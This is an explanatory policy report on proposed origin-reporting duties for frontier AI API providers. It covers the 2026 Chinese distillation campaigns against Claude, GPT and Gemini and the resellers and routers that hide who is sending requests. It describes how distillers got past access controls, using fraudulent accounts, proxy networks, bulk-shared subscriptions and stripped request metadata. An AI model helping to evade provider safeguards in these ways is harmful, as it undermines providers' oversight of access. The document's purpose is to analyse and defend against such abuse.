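# Reporting the Origin of API Customers at Frontier AI Providers

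## What origin reporting is and what it is meant to reveal

Origin reporting is a proposed duty on companies that sell access to frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. These few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would have to tell a public authority where their customers are and who owns or controls them. The reports would be meant to expose developers who copy a model's abilities through bought or fraudulent access, and customers who hide their location or their owners. As of December 2026, no law in force appears to impose exactly this duty, and no single document sets out the whole proposal. Its parts are spread across writing on cloud computing, export controls and the copying of AI models.

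### Access through an API

Most businesses that build on a frontier model use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. The customer opens an account, provides a payment method and receives a key, a string of characters that its software attaches to every request. The provider's servers check the key, run the model, return the answer and add the usage to the customer's bill.

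*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts what a provider learns about a customer into four kinds of signal: the prompts; the account's identity, such as its email, credit card and billing address; the network a request comes from, chiefly its internet protocol (IP) address; and the customer's behaviour over time, such as its volume of requests. Origin reporting would draw on the last three kinds, which are non-content records because they exclude the prompts and the model's answers.

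A provider can use the same records to block access from a country by rejecting billing addresses, bank cards and IP addresses from that country. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access in China and Hong Kong, while Google permits use from Hong Kong under policies that ban copying its models.

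A country block of this kind doesn't require the provider to know who is really making a request, but this also makes it possible to evade. An API key works for anyone who holds it. A server in Singapore can forward a request from Shanghai so that it arrives with a Singapore address. An intermediary (a reseller, routing service or proxy between the end customer and the provider) can send requests under its own credentials, so the provider sees only the intermediary's account. The block therefore stops people who are candid or careless about their location, but is much less effective against anyone willing to pay for a way around it.

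### Location and ownership

A provider can know the true location of every customer without knowing who owns them. Suppose a software company in Singapore opens an account with its Singapore address and pays with a card from a Singapore bank. Its engineers work in Singapore and send their requests from there, but a holding company in Beijing owns all of its shares. The customer's geographic origin, the place from which it operates or sends requests, is Singapore, and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is in Beijing. A block on customers located in China would not affect this company, even though all the information in the provider's file is accurate.

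If engineers in Beijing start using the same account through a server in Singapore, the ownership stays the same, but the geographic origin becomes Beijing and the provider's file is wrong. Good network monitoring might catch this change, but it would not identify the parent company. For that, the provider needs corporate registries and documents from the customer, which do not help locate the engineers. A duty to report "origin" therefore has to specify whether it means ownership or geographic origin, or require both, in which case providers must collect two kinds of evidence.

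Ownership can be traced to a beneficial owner or to an ultimate parent, and the two tests can give different answers. A beneficial owner is an individual who ultimately owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adopts the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. Five partners with equal shares would each fall below 25 percent, so only those with substantial control would count. The ultimate parent is a company, usually classified by where it has its headquarters. An export rule of November 2026 on chips and data centres uses this test (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A Singapore start-up owned directly by two residents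 of Beijing has no parent company, so a report on parents would class it as Singaporean, while a report on beneficial owners would not.

### Why distillation makes origin matter

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a stronger "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on its responses. The practice is ordinary, as Toner explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research, which the industry largely accepts so long as they do not build a commercial rival. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation, CNAS notes. Adversarial distillation uses outputs obtained at scale through access the provider did not authorise, as in the campaigns that US agencies attributed to six China-based firms in September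 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not give the copier the model's parameters, which stay on the provider's servers, and its value to the copier is disputed. Toner considers the public evidence unclear. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), grants that a teacher's outputs do not always improve the student. CNAS infers from the effort Chinese firms put into the campaigns that the firms must be benefiting from them.

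Since lawful and adversarial distillation use the same technique, a single request seldom reveals its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless, and only the pattern of many such prompts distinguishes it from normal use. The customer's origin provides further evidence. A provider would have reason to question a million variations on that prompt from a subsidiary of a rival AI developer, but might not if they came from an insurance company. Origin doesn't prove purpose, however, because the Singapore subsidiary may be running a help desk, and an adversarial distiller may give a genuine address in a country with no restrictions.

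### Checking, recording, reporting, refusing

People often use "know your customer" (KYC) for four different duties. Strictly, KYC means verifying a customer's identity, and often that of its owners, before or during service. Recordkeeping means storing the results so that an investigator can consult them later. Reporting means sending some of that record to the government. Refusing service means turning the customer away or closing the account.

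A law can require providers to identify customers, report them or refuse them service, and it can impose any of these duties without the others. As Allison and Triolo (2024) described it in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, but to report only those who trained large AI models. Companies would have had to cut customers off only if the government invoked a further power. Providers that block whole countries already refuse service without reporting anybody. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that developers could vet people who seek access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmful and legitimate ends, much as banks vet their customers. Developers would use this vetting to decide who gets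 access, so they would need to check people and refuse some of them, but not report them.

Origin reporting is most likely to fall short if providers don't check what customers tell them. The provider would pass on whatever customers had entered in a form, so the government would receive false entries along with honest ones. Even a true entry might not help. In the Singapore example, the form might ask only for an address, and the answer "Singapore" would be accurate but wouldn't reveal who owns the customer. Any version of origin reporting meant to reveal ownership therefore needs to require providers to check, and to specify how far up the ownership chain they must look.

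Reporting customers' origin can make sense even when the provider doesn't refuse them service. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which they thought would reduce American market share while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They wanted the government to see the use first and restrict it selectively. They reasoned that a provider can end remote access at any moment, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. An API provider can likewise end access by disabling the customer's key.

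### Three forms of report

An aggregate report gives periodic totals of use by country and ownership category, without naming any customer. For each quarter, it might give the number of accounts and the volume of requests from customers in Singapore, broken down by the country of the ultimate parent. The company in the example would be counted only as part of one of these totals. An official could learn that Chinese-owned use from Singapore had doubled, but not which customers accounted for the increase.

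A customer-level report names each covered customer and its owners. It could include details like those Egan and Heim list for checks on cloud customers. For the company, they list its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner, they list the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The report would name the Singapore company and its Beijing parent, along with every other customer within the rule's scope, nearly all of whom would be of no interest to the authority.

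A provider files a triggered report on a single customer only when that customer meets a threshold or shows a warning sign. The report could contain the same details as a customer-level entry, plus the reason for filing. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as IP addresses in a country of concern, an owner or board with significant ties to one, large data flows to or from one, and capital from an unclear source. A trigger based on ownership would flag the Singapore company on its first day, while one based on volume would not flag it until its use grew. Even then, the volume trigger might miss it, because a customer who knows the threshold can split its use into portions that each stay below it. Egan and Heim expected cloud customers to try this and made providers responsible for detecting when one entity is behind several accounts.

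### From rented computing power to model access

Most of this vocabulary comes from proposals about computing power, or "compute". When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them through the cloud. They proposed a KYC scheme for compute providers, chiefly the large cloud companies. It would apply above a threshold of total computation, set at first around the amount used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so it would cover only a handful of models. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data. Above the threshold, the provider would verify the customer and its beneficial owners, keep records, watch for changes in use and report to the government any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile. Updated export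 rules would also bar providers from serving companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties under trade restrictions, without a licence. The scheme therefore includes all four duties, and its report is a triggered one.

Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover API customers. An API sells inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. Their paper leaves inference out of scope, remarking only that oversight of computing power for deployment might become a policy tool in future. Their threshold would also be hard to apply to API customers, who rent no chips and may train their own models on hardware that the provider never sees.

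Later proposals came closer to covering model providers, but unevenly. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their own work, but not on their customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still applied KYC to large-scale computing, with logs that tie each use to a verified identity.

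In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing models after their training, Ansari (2026) argues that KYC and record-keeping duties "can in principle apply" to inference as well as training, but adds that nobody has worked out how they would operate there. Training clusters have a few large customers who commit to long jobs. API requests are far more numerous, many come from software, and monitoring them affects users' privacy more directly.

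The Atlantic Council goes furthest on ownership. Its July 2026 article argues that AI controls on named countries and firms will fail as they have in the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries across borders to escape any one country's export controls. It asks policymakers to require "Know Your Vendor" rules and the disclosure of beneficial owners at every link of the supply chain, for both resellers of AI services and business customers. As a first step, it suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on a listed company to firms in which it owns half or more, and which BIS had suspended until November 2026. The article does not specify who would receive the disclosures, how often customers would make them, or how small a customer would have to be to be exempt. A reseller could therefore comply by naming its owners only to OpenAI, without informing any public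 authority.

Other writers on distillation in 2026 want different things from government. CNAS asks for legal guidance that would let companies share non-content signals with one another, an industry forum for doing so, and best practices that could include verifying business customers. It would also have the National Security Agency pass intelligence to the providers, the opposite direction from origin reporting. IAPS recommends that the government consider trade restrictions and sanctions against the firms responsible, along with federal standards of defence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) sets out sanctions in three escalating phases. Toner does favour more disclosure by AI companies, but her list of what is worth sharing covers test results, training goals, safety analyses, internal use of AI and whistleblower reports, not the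 origin of customers. She also warns that many measures against distillation would mistakenly flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use.

A full proposal for origin reporting by model providers thus has to combine the triggered report from Egan and Heim with the supply-chain coverage from the Atlantic Council. The best argument for combining them comes from CNAS, although it does not draw that conclusion itself. It argues that companies hold the detailed evidence but each sees only its own part of a campaign, while the government can punish offenders but lacks the evidence. Reports to a common authority could bring the parts together, but only as far as the providers' records are accurate, and a distiller who uses purchased credentials appears in those records under someone else's name.

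## The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Three American developers published accounts of adversarial distillation in February 2026: OpenAI and Google on the 12th, and Anthropic on the 23rd. Anthropic explained in detail how it traced the activity to particular firms. In September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. Where the published accounts explain how investigators identified a firm, they mostly cite traces that its staff and systems left in the traffic, and rarely the locations or owners that customers had stated.

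### Anthropic's account

Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic did not give a full breakdown of the accounts by developer, but it said Moonshot used hundreds. It also described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If the 24,000 accounts include that network's, an intermediary ran most of them, and some also carried unrelated customers' requests.

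Anthropic's restriction on access from China also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Because it covers both location and ownership, a truthful answer about either would have disqualified all three firms. The accounts must have been opened either with a false answer at sign-up or without anyone asking about location or ownership.

The firms targeted different capabilities. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks over many steps, and on tool use. Moonshot targeted those skills too, along with data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer through its screen. DeepSeek's smaller campaign targeted reasoning. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which produces training data on how to reason. Others had Claude grade answers against a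 marking scheme, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as the reward signal in training its own model. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks it probably wanted for teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

Anthropic said that it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using correlated IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, sightings of the same actors by other companies. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic first linked separate accounts that sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. This evidence from behaviour and account identity showed that one operator was behind the accounts, but not who it was. Anthropic then identified the operator by tracing request metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

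Moonshot's campaign was harder to detect because it used several types of account and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic again identified the firm from request metadata, this time by matching it to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It caught this campaign while MiniMax was still training the model in question. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider could notice this behavioural sign without reading a prompt, from records of which model an account calls and how often.

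So two of the three attributions depended on who worked for the firm. Corporate registries would not have supplied that information, since a researcher can work for a company without owning any of it. IP addresses may have helped by indicating location, but Anthropic described correlating them, which can link accounts wherever they are, and didn't report that an address in China had exposed anyone. It cited no evidence from ownership records. It also didn't say what was in the "request metadata" that mattered most. If the term covers only technical details such as account identifiers, a provider could pass the decisive evidence to an authority as non-content records. If it includes anything a user typed, a report limited to non-content records would omit the link to the firm.

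Anthropic afterwards tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. A legislator designing a reporting duty would be most inclined to exempt universities and young companies because of the cost, but that exemption would cover the routes through which many of the fraudulent accounts came.

### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

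In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, noted in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that, by OpenAI's account, the extraction had continued over the following year.

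According to Just Security's summary of the memo, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and had systematically harvested model outputs. Accusing a company's employees implies some evidence of identity, because OpenAI could not have known whose staff sent the requests if it knew only that they came from China. As with Anthropic's cases, affiliation with the company appears to have mattered more than the company's location or shareholders. CNAS adds that OpenAI saw the methods of evasion change in response to new protections and described the activity as a "maturing ecosystem". These observations of behaviour over time do not themselves identify a firm.

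Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hostile activity online, reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it works through before answering. The sender's purpose was clear from the nature and number of the prompts.

Accounts of the report differ on whether Google also identified the sender. Mahmood, in written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026, listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks. CNAS says in one place that Google documented the activity without explicitly identifying particular actors, and in another that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence. The first CNAS statement is more specific and safer to rely on. If it is correct, Google knew what a customer was doing but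 published nothing about where the customer was or who owned it.

### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI released *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, lists it as AA26-251A. It appears to be the latest detailed public disclosure. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes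 that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

The agencies listed the models each firm had used and the skills it was after. For example, Alibaba wanted to improve its Qwen models at software engineering and customer service, and StepFun wanted better coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model. According to the agencies, Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about four months after it publicly named Moonshot and announced tighter verification. If the agencies are right, being publicly named and facing better checks on some account types did not stop Moonshot from accessing the newer model.

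The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download. A developer can run it on its own machines without an account, so no provider would have a record of its use to report. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. MiniMax was an excluded customer, but this use may not have been distillation, and a report on the customer's origin would look the same either way.

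The dates for DeepSeek are also imprecise. The agencies wrote that it used outputs from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the stated period and months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined two periods of activity. The discrepancy doesn't refute the accusation, but it makes the list unreliable for determining which American models' outputs went into which Chinese model.

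The evidence behind the six attributions is mostly unpublished. SecureWorld's summary mentions groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and far more queries on a single topic than ordinary use would produce. It also reports that StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts. This evidence concerns the accounts' identity and behaviour. The agencies gave the formal names of several of the companies, such as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd., but did not trace shareholders or parent companies in their attribution section. Location appears mainly as something the firms concealed by reaching the models through cloud providers, aggregators and a grey market of proxies that bypass regional restrictions.

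According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), operators also remove identifying information from requests. Request metadata helped Anthropic identify all three firms it named in February. If distillers now routinely clean that metadata, providers will find it harder to identify them and will have to rely more on verification at sign-up.

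### What the agencies advised on customers

In their summary, the agencies recommend three immediate actions for American AI companies: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour; subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful; and sharing intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators. Identity verification is not one of the three, but according to Help Net Security, the agencies' fuller recommendations call for stronger verification of account identity and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with as much usage as a large business.

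Help Net Security's account does not mention checking a customer's owners or parent company. Most of the warning signs it lists are behavioural: use around the clock without the pauses of a human working day, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and coordinated activity across accounts. Sudden changes in identifying metadata are the closest to a sign based on origin. The agencies want companies to share similar information: IP addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing. These are all non-content records, and none identifies an owner.

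The agencies found that firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers because this was cheaper. A reporting duty that covered only API accounts would miss these subscriptions, since a subscriber to a chatbot or coding tool is not necessarily an API customer. A duty limited to businesses would also miss them, because each subscription may look like an individual's.

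The advice on sharing comes closest to a triggered report, because a company would pass on indicators once it suspected a campaign, but companies can ignore it. The agencies want the sharing to span the US government, private industry and allied nations. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would convene it or what legal protection participants would have.

A company that follows the agencies' advice will also make mistakes. eSecurity Planet warns that large corporate workloads can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so volume alone does not prove malicious use. SecureWorld raises the same problem about altered answers, because the agencies advise against telling suspects that their service has changed. A misjudged legitimate customer would receive worse answers and have no way to find out why. Toner (2026) described companies' efforts to detect and prevent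 misuse as having "mixed success", and observed that they must trade prevention off against easy access to their products. Knowing more about who customers are could reduce false alarms, provided that their identities are real.

### What others have checked

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they were wronged. They hold the logs, chose what to publish, and have commercial reasons to discourage rivals from copying their models. Anthropic also has a policy interest, and used its disclosure to support export controls on chips, arguing that distillation at scale requires advanced hardware and that the Chinese firms' rapid progress doesn't show the controls are failing. These interests don't make its account false. Its counts are specific, and naming the employers of senior staff on bad evidence would at least embarrass it. But no outside researcher appears to have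 examined the traffic.

Anthropic reported corroboration from industry partners that had observed the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence than one company's word, but Anthropic didn't name the partners or say which of the three campaigns they had helped to confirm. Outsiders can look at the product plans that Anthropic compared with MiniMax's traffic, but not at the traffic itself.

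The September advisory gives the February disclosures official support and also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. But it is only partly independent of them. It repeats the account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Some of the detail, such as how StepFun organised its employees' accounts, may have come from other sources, but without the underlying data a reader can't tell which findings the agencies made and which they took from the companies. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, eSecurity Planet reports. It described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique, which doesn't answer the charge that firms used false accounts to get access.

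There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers obtained access they were not allowed to have. Two companies and three agencies have made overlapping claims about DeepSeek in particular. The evidence on total volume is weaker, because the figures depend on what each provider detected, and the evidence on how much the data helped is weaker still.

### How much distillation contributes

CNAS infers from the firms' effort that distillation is worthwhile, because for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not. The agencies similarly concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the firms' model development.

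The firms' spending reasonably suggests that distillation helps, but it does not show by how much. A company will pay for something that saves it a month of work as well as for something it can't do without. SecureWorld reports that the proxies sell access at a fraction of the official rate, and the less the firms paid, the less their spending shows about what they gained. MiniMax's use of Claude Code for everyday programming also suggests that some of the traffic may have had a purpose other than distillation.

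CNAS supported its case with an estimate of how many tokens were extracted. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, put Anthropic's 16 million exchanges at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS applied the same method to Google's 100,000 prompts and added 1 billion to 2.5 billion tokens. It also cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage at which a developer trains a model to imitate good answers. CNAS wrote that the extracted tokens would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three firms.

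If exchanges were of similar length across the campaigns, dividing the tokens as Anthropic divided the exchanges would give MiniMax about 120 billion to 325 billion tokens, or 19 to 51 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, which CNAS used as its yardstick. Moonshot would have obtained 5 to 13 times the size of that set. DeepSeek would have obtained only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the set contained, although the set was DeepSeek's own. Not every token would have served for imitation. When DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, the useful product was a score for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying problems and receiving rewards, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of a score's value. Lambert's figures therefore show roughly how much text passed through the accounts, but not how much capability the labs gained from it.

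Sokhansanj draws the opposite lesson from the same disclosure in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). He notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's most powerful. If distillation were decisive, the heaviest user should have the clearest advantage. He suggests that DeepSeek's activity may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. As evidence, he cites Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

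Sokhansanj's point is a good answer to anyone who treats the size of a campaign as a measure of its effect, but Anthropic could count only the traffic to Claude that it detected. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting outputs from OpenAI's models for a year or more, and the agencies, writing two months after Sokhansanj, added Gemini and Grok to the list. DeepSeek may have obtained most of its data elsewhere, so its small share of the traffic Anthropic counted is weak evidence that it extracted little in total.

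Part of the disagreement is about what the distillers obtained. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers getting full, non-public chains of reasoning, which would be worth much more than ordinary answers. The agencies have since stated that MiniMax distilled chain-of-thought reasoning, and Help Net Security reports that they said the same of Z.AI. But the term can also cover explanations written after the answer. When DeepSeek asked Claude to explain an answer it had already given, it got a plausible account of the reasoning, which isn't necessarily the reasoning that produced the answer. Anthropic said Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, but didn't report how far it succeeded.

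Lambert doesn't clearly take either side. CNAS relies on his token estimates, while Sokhansanj cites him for the view that distillation is a useful way to train smaller models, many of them open for anyone to use. Both sides can be right, since distillation may greatly help a small model but add little to one already near the frontier. Sokhansanj thinks nobody yet knows which case the Chinese firms' best models resemble, which is close to Toner's view of the public evidence. Anthropic has not published enough evidence to support its claim that the Chinese firms' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

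CNAS offers three other lines of evidence. Some Chinese engineers have described a reliance on distillation, including a researcher at Fudan University who urged the country's AI companies to give up "shortcuts". Epoch AI tested publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvement on specific benchmarks. This shows that distillation can work, but not whether or how much it helped DeepSeek or MiniMax. And China has few firms that supply expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models. This is suggestive, but they could also be producing the data in-house.

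Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. CNAS acknowledges that analysts lack the developer's starting model, its private training data, and the distilled outputs, which are scattered among American companies. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. CNAS found that Chinese models came closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected if they had distilled those skills, but also if their developers had prioritized work that earns money.

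CNAS nonetheless thinks the existing evidence is enough to act on. Sokhansanj would first have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities or removes safeguards, and whether models already open to the public would give the same help. In the meantime, he supports a more active government role in collecting threat information and identifying networks of fraudulent accounts, because unauthorised access is a problem whatever the copier gains from it.

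That is a narrower justification for origin reporting than the claim that distillation drives Chinese progress, and the 2026 disclosures support it better. Reports from several providers could also improve the estimates of scale by showing whether DeepSeek, which sent relatively few requests to Anthropic, sent more to other providers. They couldn't show how valuable the data was, because a count of requests includes neither the answers the distiller collected nor the model it trained on them.

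## Resellers and routing services between the provider and the user

Suppose an engineer at the Singapore software company with the Beijing parent asks Claude to fix an error in some code. The request can go directly to Anthropic from the company's own account, or through a cloud platform, a commercial routing service or an unauthorised reseller. The route determines which company holds the records of who sent the request.

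### One request by four routes

When the company buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic receives all four kinds of signal that CNAS distinguishes: prompts, identity, network and behaviour. But it learns nothing about the company's parent in Beijing unless it asks, so it may not notice that its ban on Chinese subsidiaries applies. Since September 2025, that ban has covered any firm more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions.

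Amazon Web Services (AWS) also sells Claude, through a service called Bedrock. Requests sent through Bedrock go to AWS, which holds all four signals, while Anthropic may see few of them or none. AWS promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the companies that developed the models. It has a strong commercial reason to keep this promise, because privacy is a large part of what cloud companies sell. But the promise may also prevent Anthropic from looking for distillation in Bedrock traffic. As CNAS quotes it, the promise covers only content, so AWS could report non-content records, such as a customer's country and owners, to an authority without breaking this particular promise.

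Cloud companies have less reason than developers to look for distillers. Their business doesn't depend on any one model keeping its lead, and their platforms also offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS adds that a cloud company's security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each hold part of the evidence, and that its contracts with developers can leave unclear which company must act. A law that required "the model provider" to report customers' origin would have the same ambiguity. It would work better if it put the duty on whichever company holds the customer's account.

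A commercial routing service such as OpenRouter gives software developers one connection to models from many companies. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router authenticates the caller, selects an upstream account, forwards the request and handles the billing. The company running the model can therefore see OpenRouter's credentials and network address in place of the developer's. The router may send the developer's next request to a different company, so no single company sees the full pattern of requests. OpenRouter says that storing prompts and answers is opt-in, but it retains metadata about each request, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). OpenRouter thus holds the information that links a request to a user, and CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share that information.

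Pooling customers this way is normal engineering and not in itself a sign of concealment. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs for running such services and found that none gave each customer a separate upstream credential by default.

An unauthorised reseller, which Chinese developers call a "transfer station", forwards requests in the same way for people the model's developer has excluded. It can usually see as much as a legitimate router. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the connections on either side of such a service are encrypted, but the service decrypts the request in between and can read or change it. A reseller that only sells login credentials may see very little. The company running the model receives the prompt, but the account it comes from may belong to someone with no connection to the engineer.

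| Route | Who holds the record | Prompts | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | On its own service |
| Cloud platform | Cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes | On its own platform |
| | Developer | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Routing service | Router | Yes, though it may not keep them | Yes | Yes | Across all the models it offers |
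| | Company running the model | Yes | The router's | The router's | A share, mixed with other users |
| Unauthorised reseller | Reseller | If it forwards requests | If it forwards requests | If it forwards requests | If it forwards requests |
| | Company running the model | Yes | A false or borrowed account | The reseller's servers | Mixed with other users |

"Identity" in the table means the details attached to an account, which may be unverified. Even under this loose definition, a report by Anthropic on these four requests would name the Singapore company only for the direct request. It would name AWS or nobody for the second, OpenRouter for the third, and the apparent owner of the reseller's account for the fourth. That apparent owner might not be the actual reseller, so the report might not identify even the intermediary.

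### The size of the resale market

According to Sun and colleagues, OpenRouter reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. In an independent model, its earlier volume was near 2 percent of all the tokens that language models process. Nathan Lambert's highest estimate for the three Claude campaigns disclosed in February was 400 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of OpenRouter's reported monthly volume. A campaign of that size could pass through a large router without noticeably changing its total traffic.

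The unauthorised market is much harder to measure. In its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on the CCP says that a service called Chatfire supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and processes over $1 million of API use a day. Another service, BianXie AI, claims more than 20,000 customers, and a third, CloseAI, lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading Chinese universities as clients. The committee cites the services' own websites for these figures, and resellers have a motive to exaggerate their size. The committee also doesn't say whether Chatfire's $1 million is at official or resale prices, which could differ by a factor of ten.

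The committee's figure of 50,000 transactions for top Claude listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, comes from Qian's June 2025 article, *How to Use Banned US Models in China*. CNAS gives the same number for the leading Claude reseller, so the two figures may both come from a single count. The number is over a year old, and one customer can make many purchases.

The main source on prices is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Qian found Claude tokens on sale for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The savings come partly from discounts, free credits and shared subscriptions and partly from fraud, but she could not establish the proportions. She also describes a layered market in which some businesses supply accounts, others forward requests and others sell to the public. Almost no business does all three, so when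 one is shut down, its suppliers and customers can find another.

Qian relied on informal conversations and desk research. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cautions that parts of her account lack independent verification. Other sources offer some support for the layered structure she describes. Chatfire describes itself as a wholesaler. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* summarises a study by Ji and colleagues, who tested 39 reseller endpoints and found that some shared access to the same stored prompts upstream. This suggests hidden dependencies between sellers, though it doesn't identify their suppliers.

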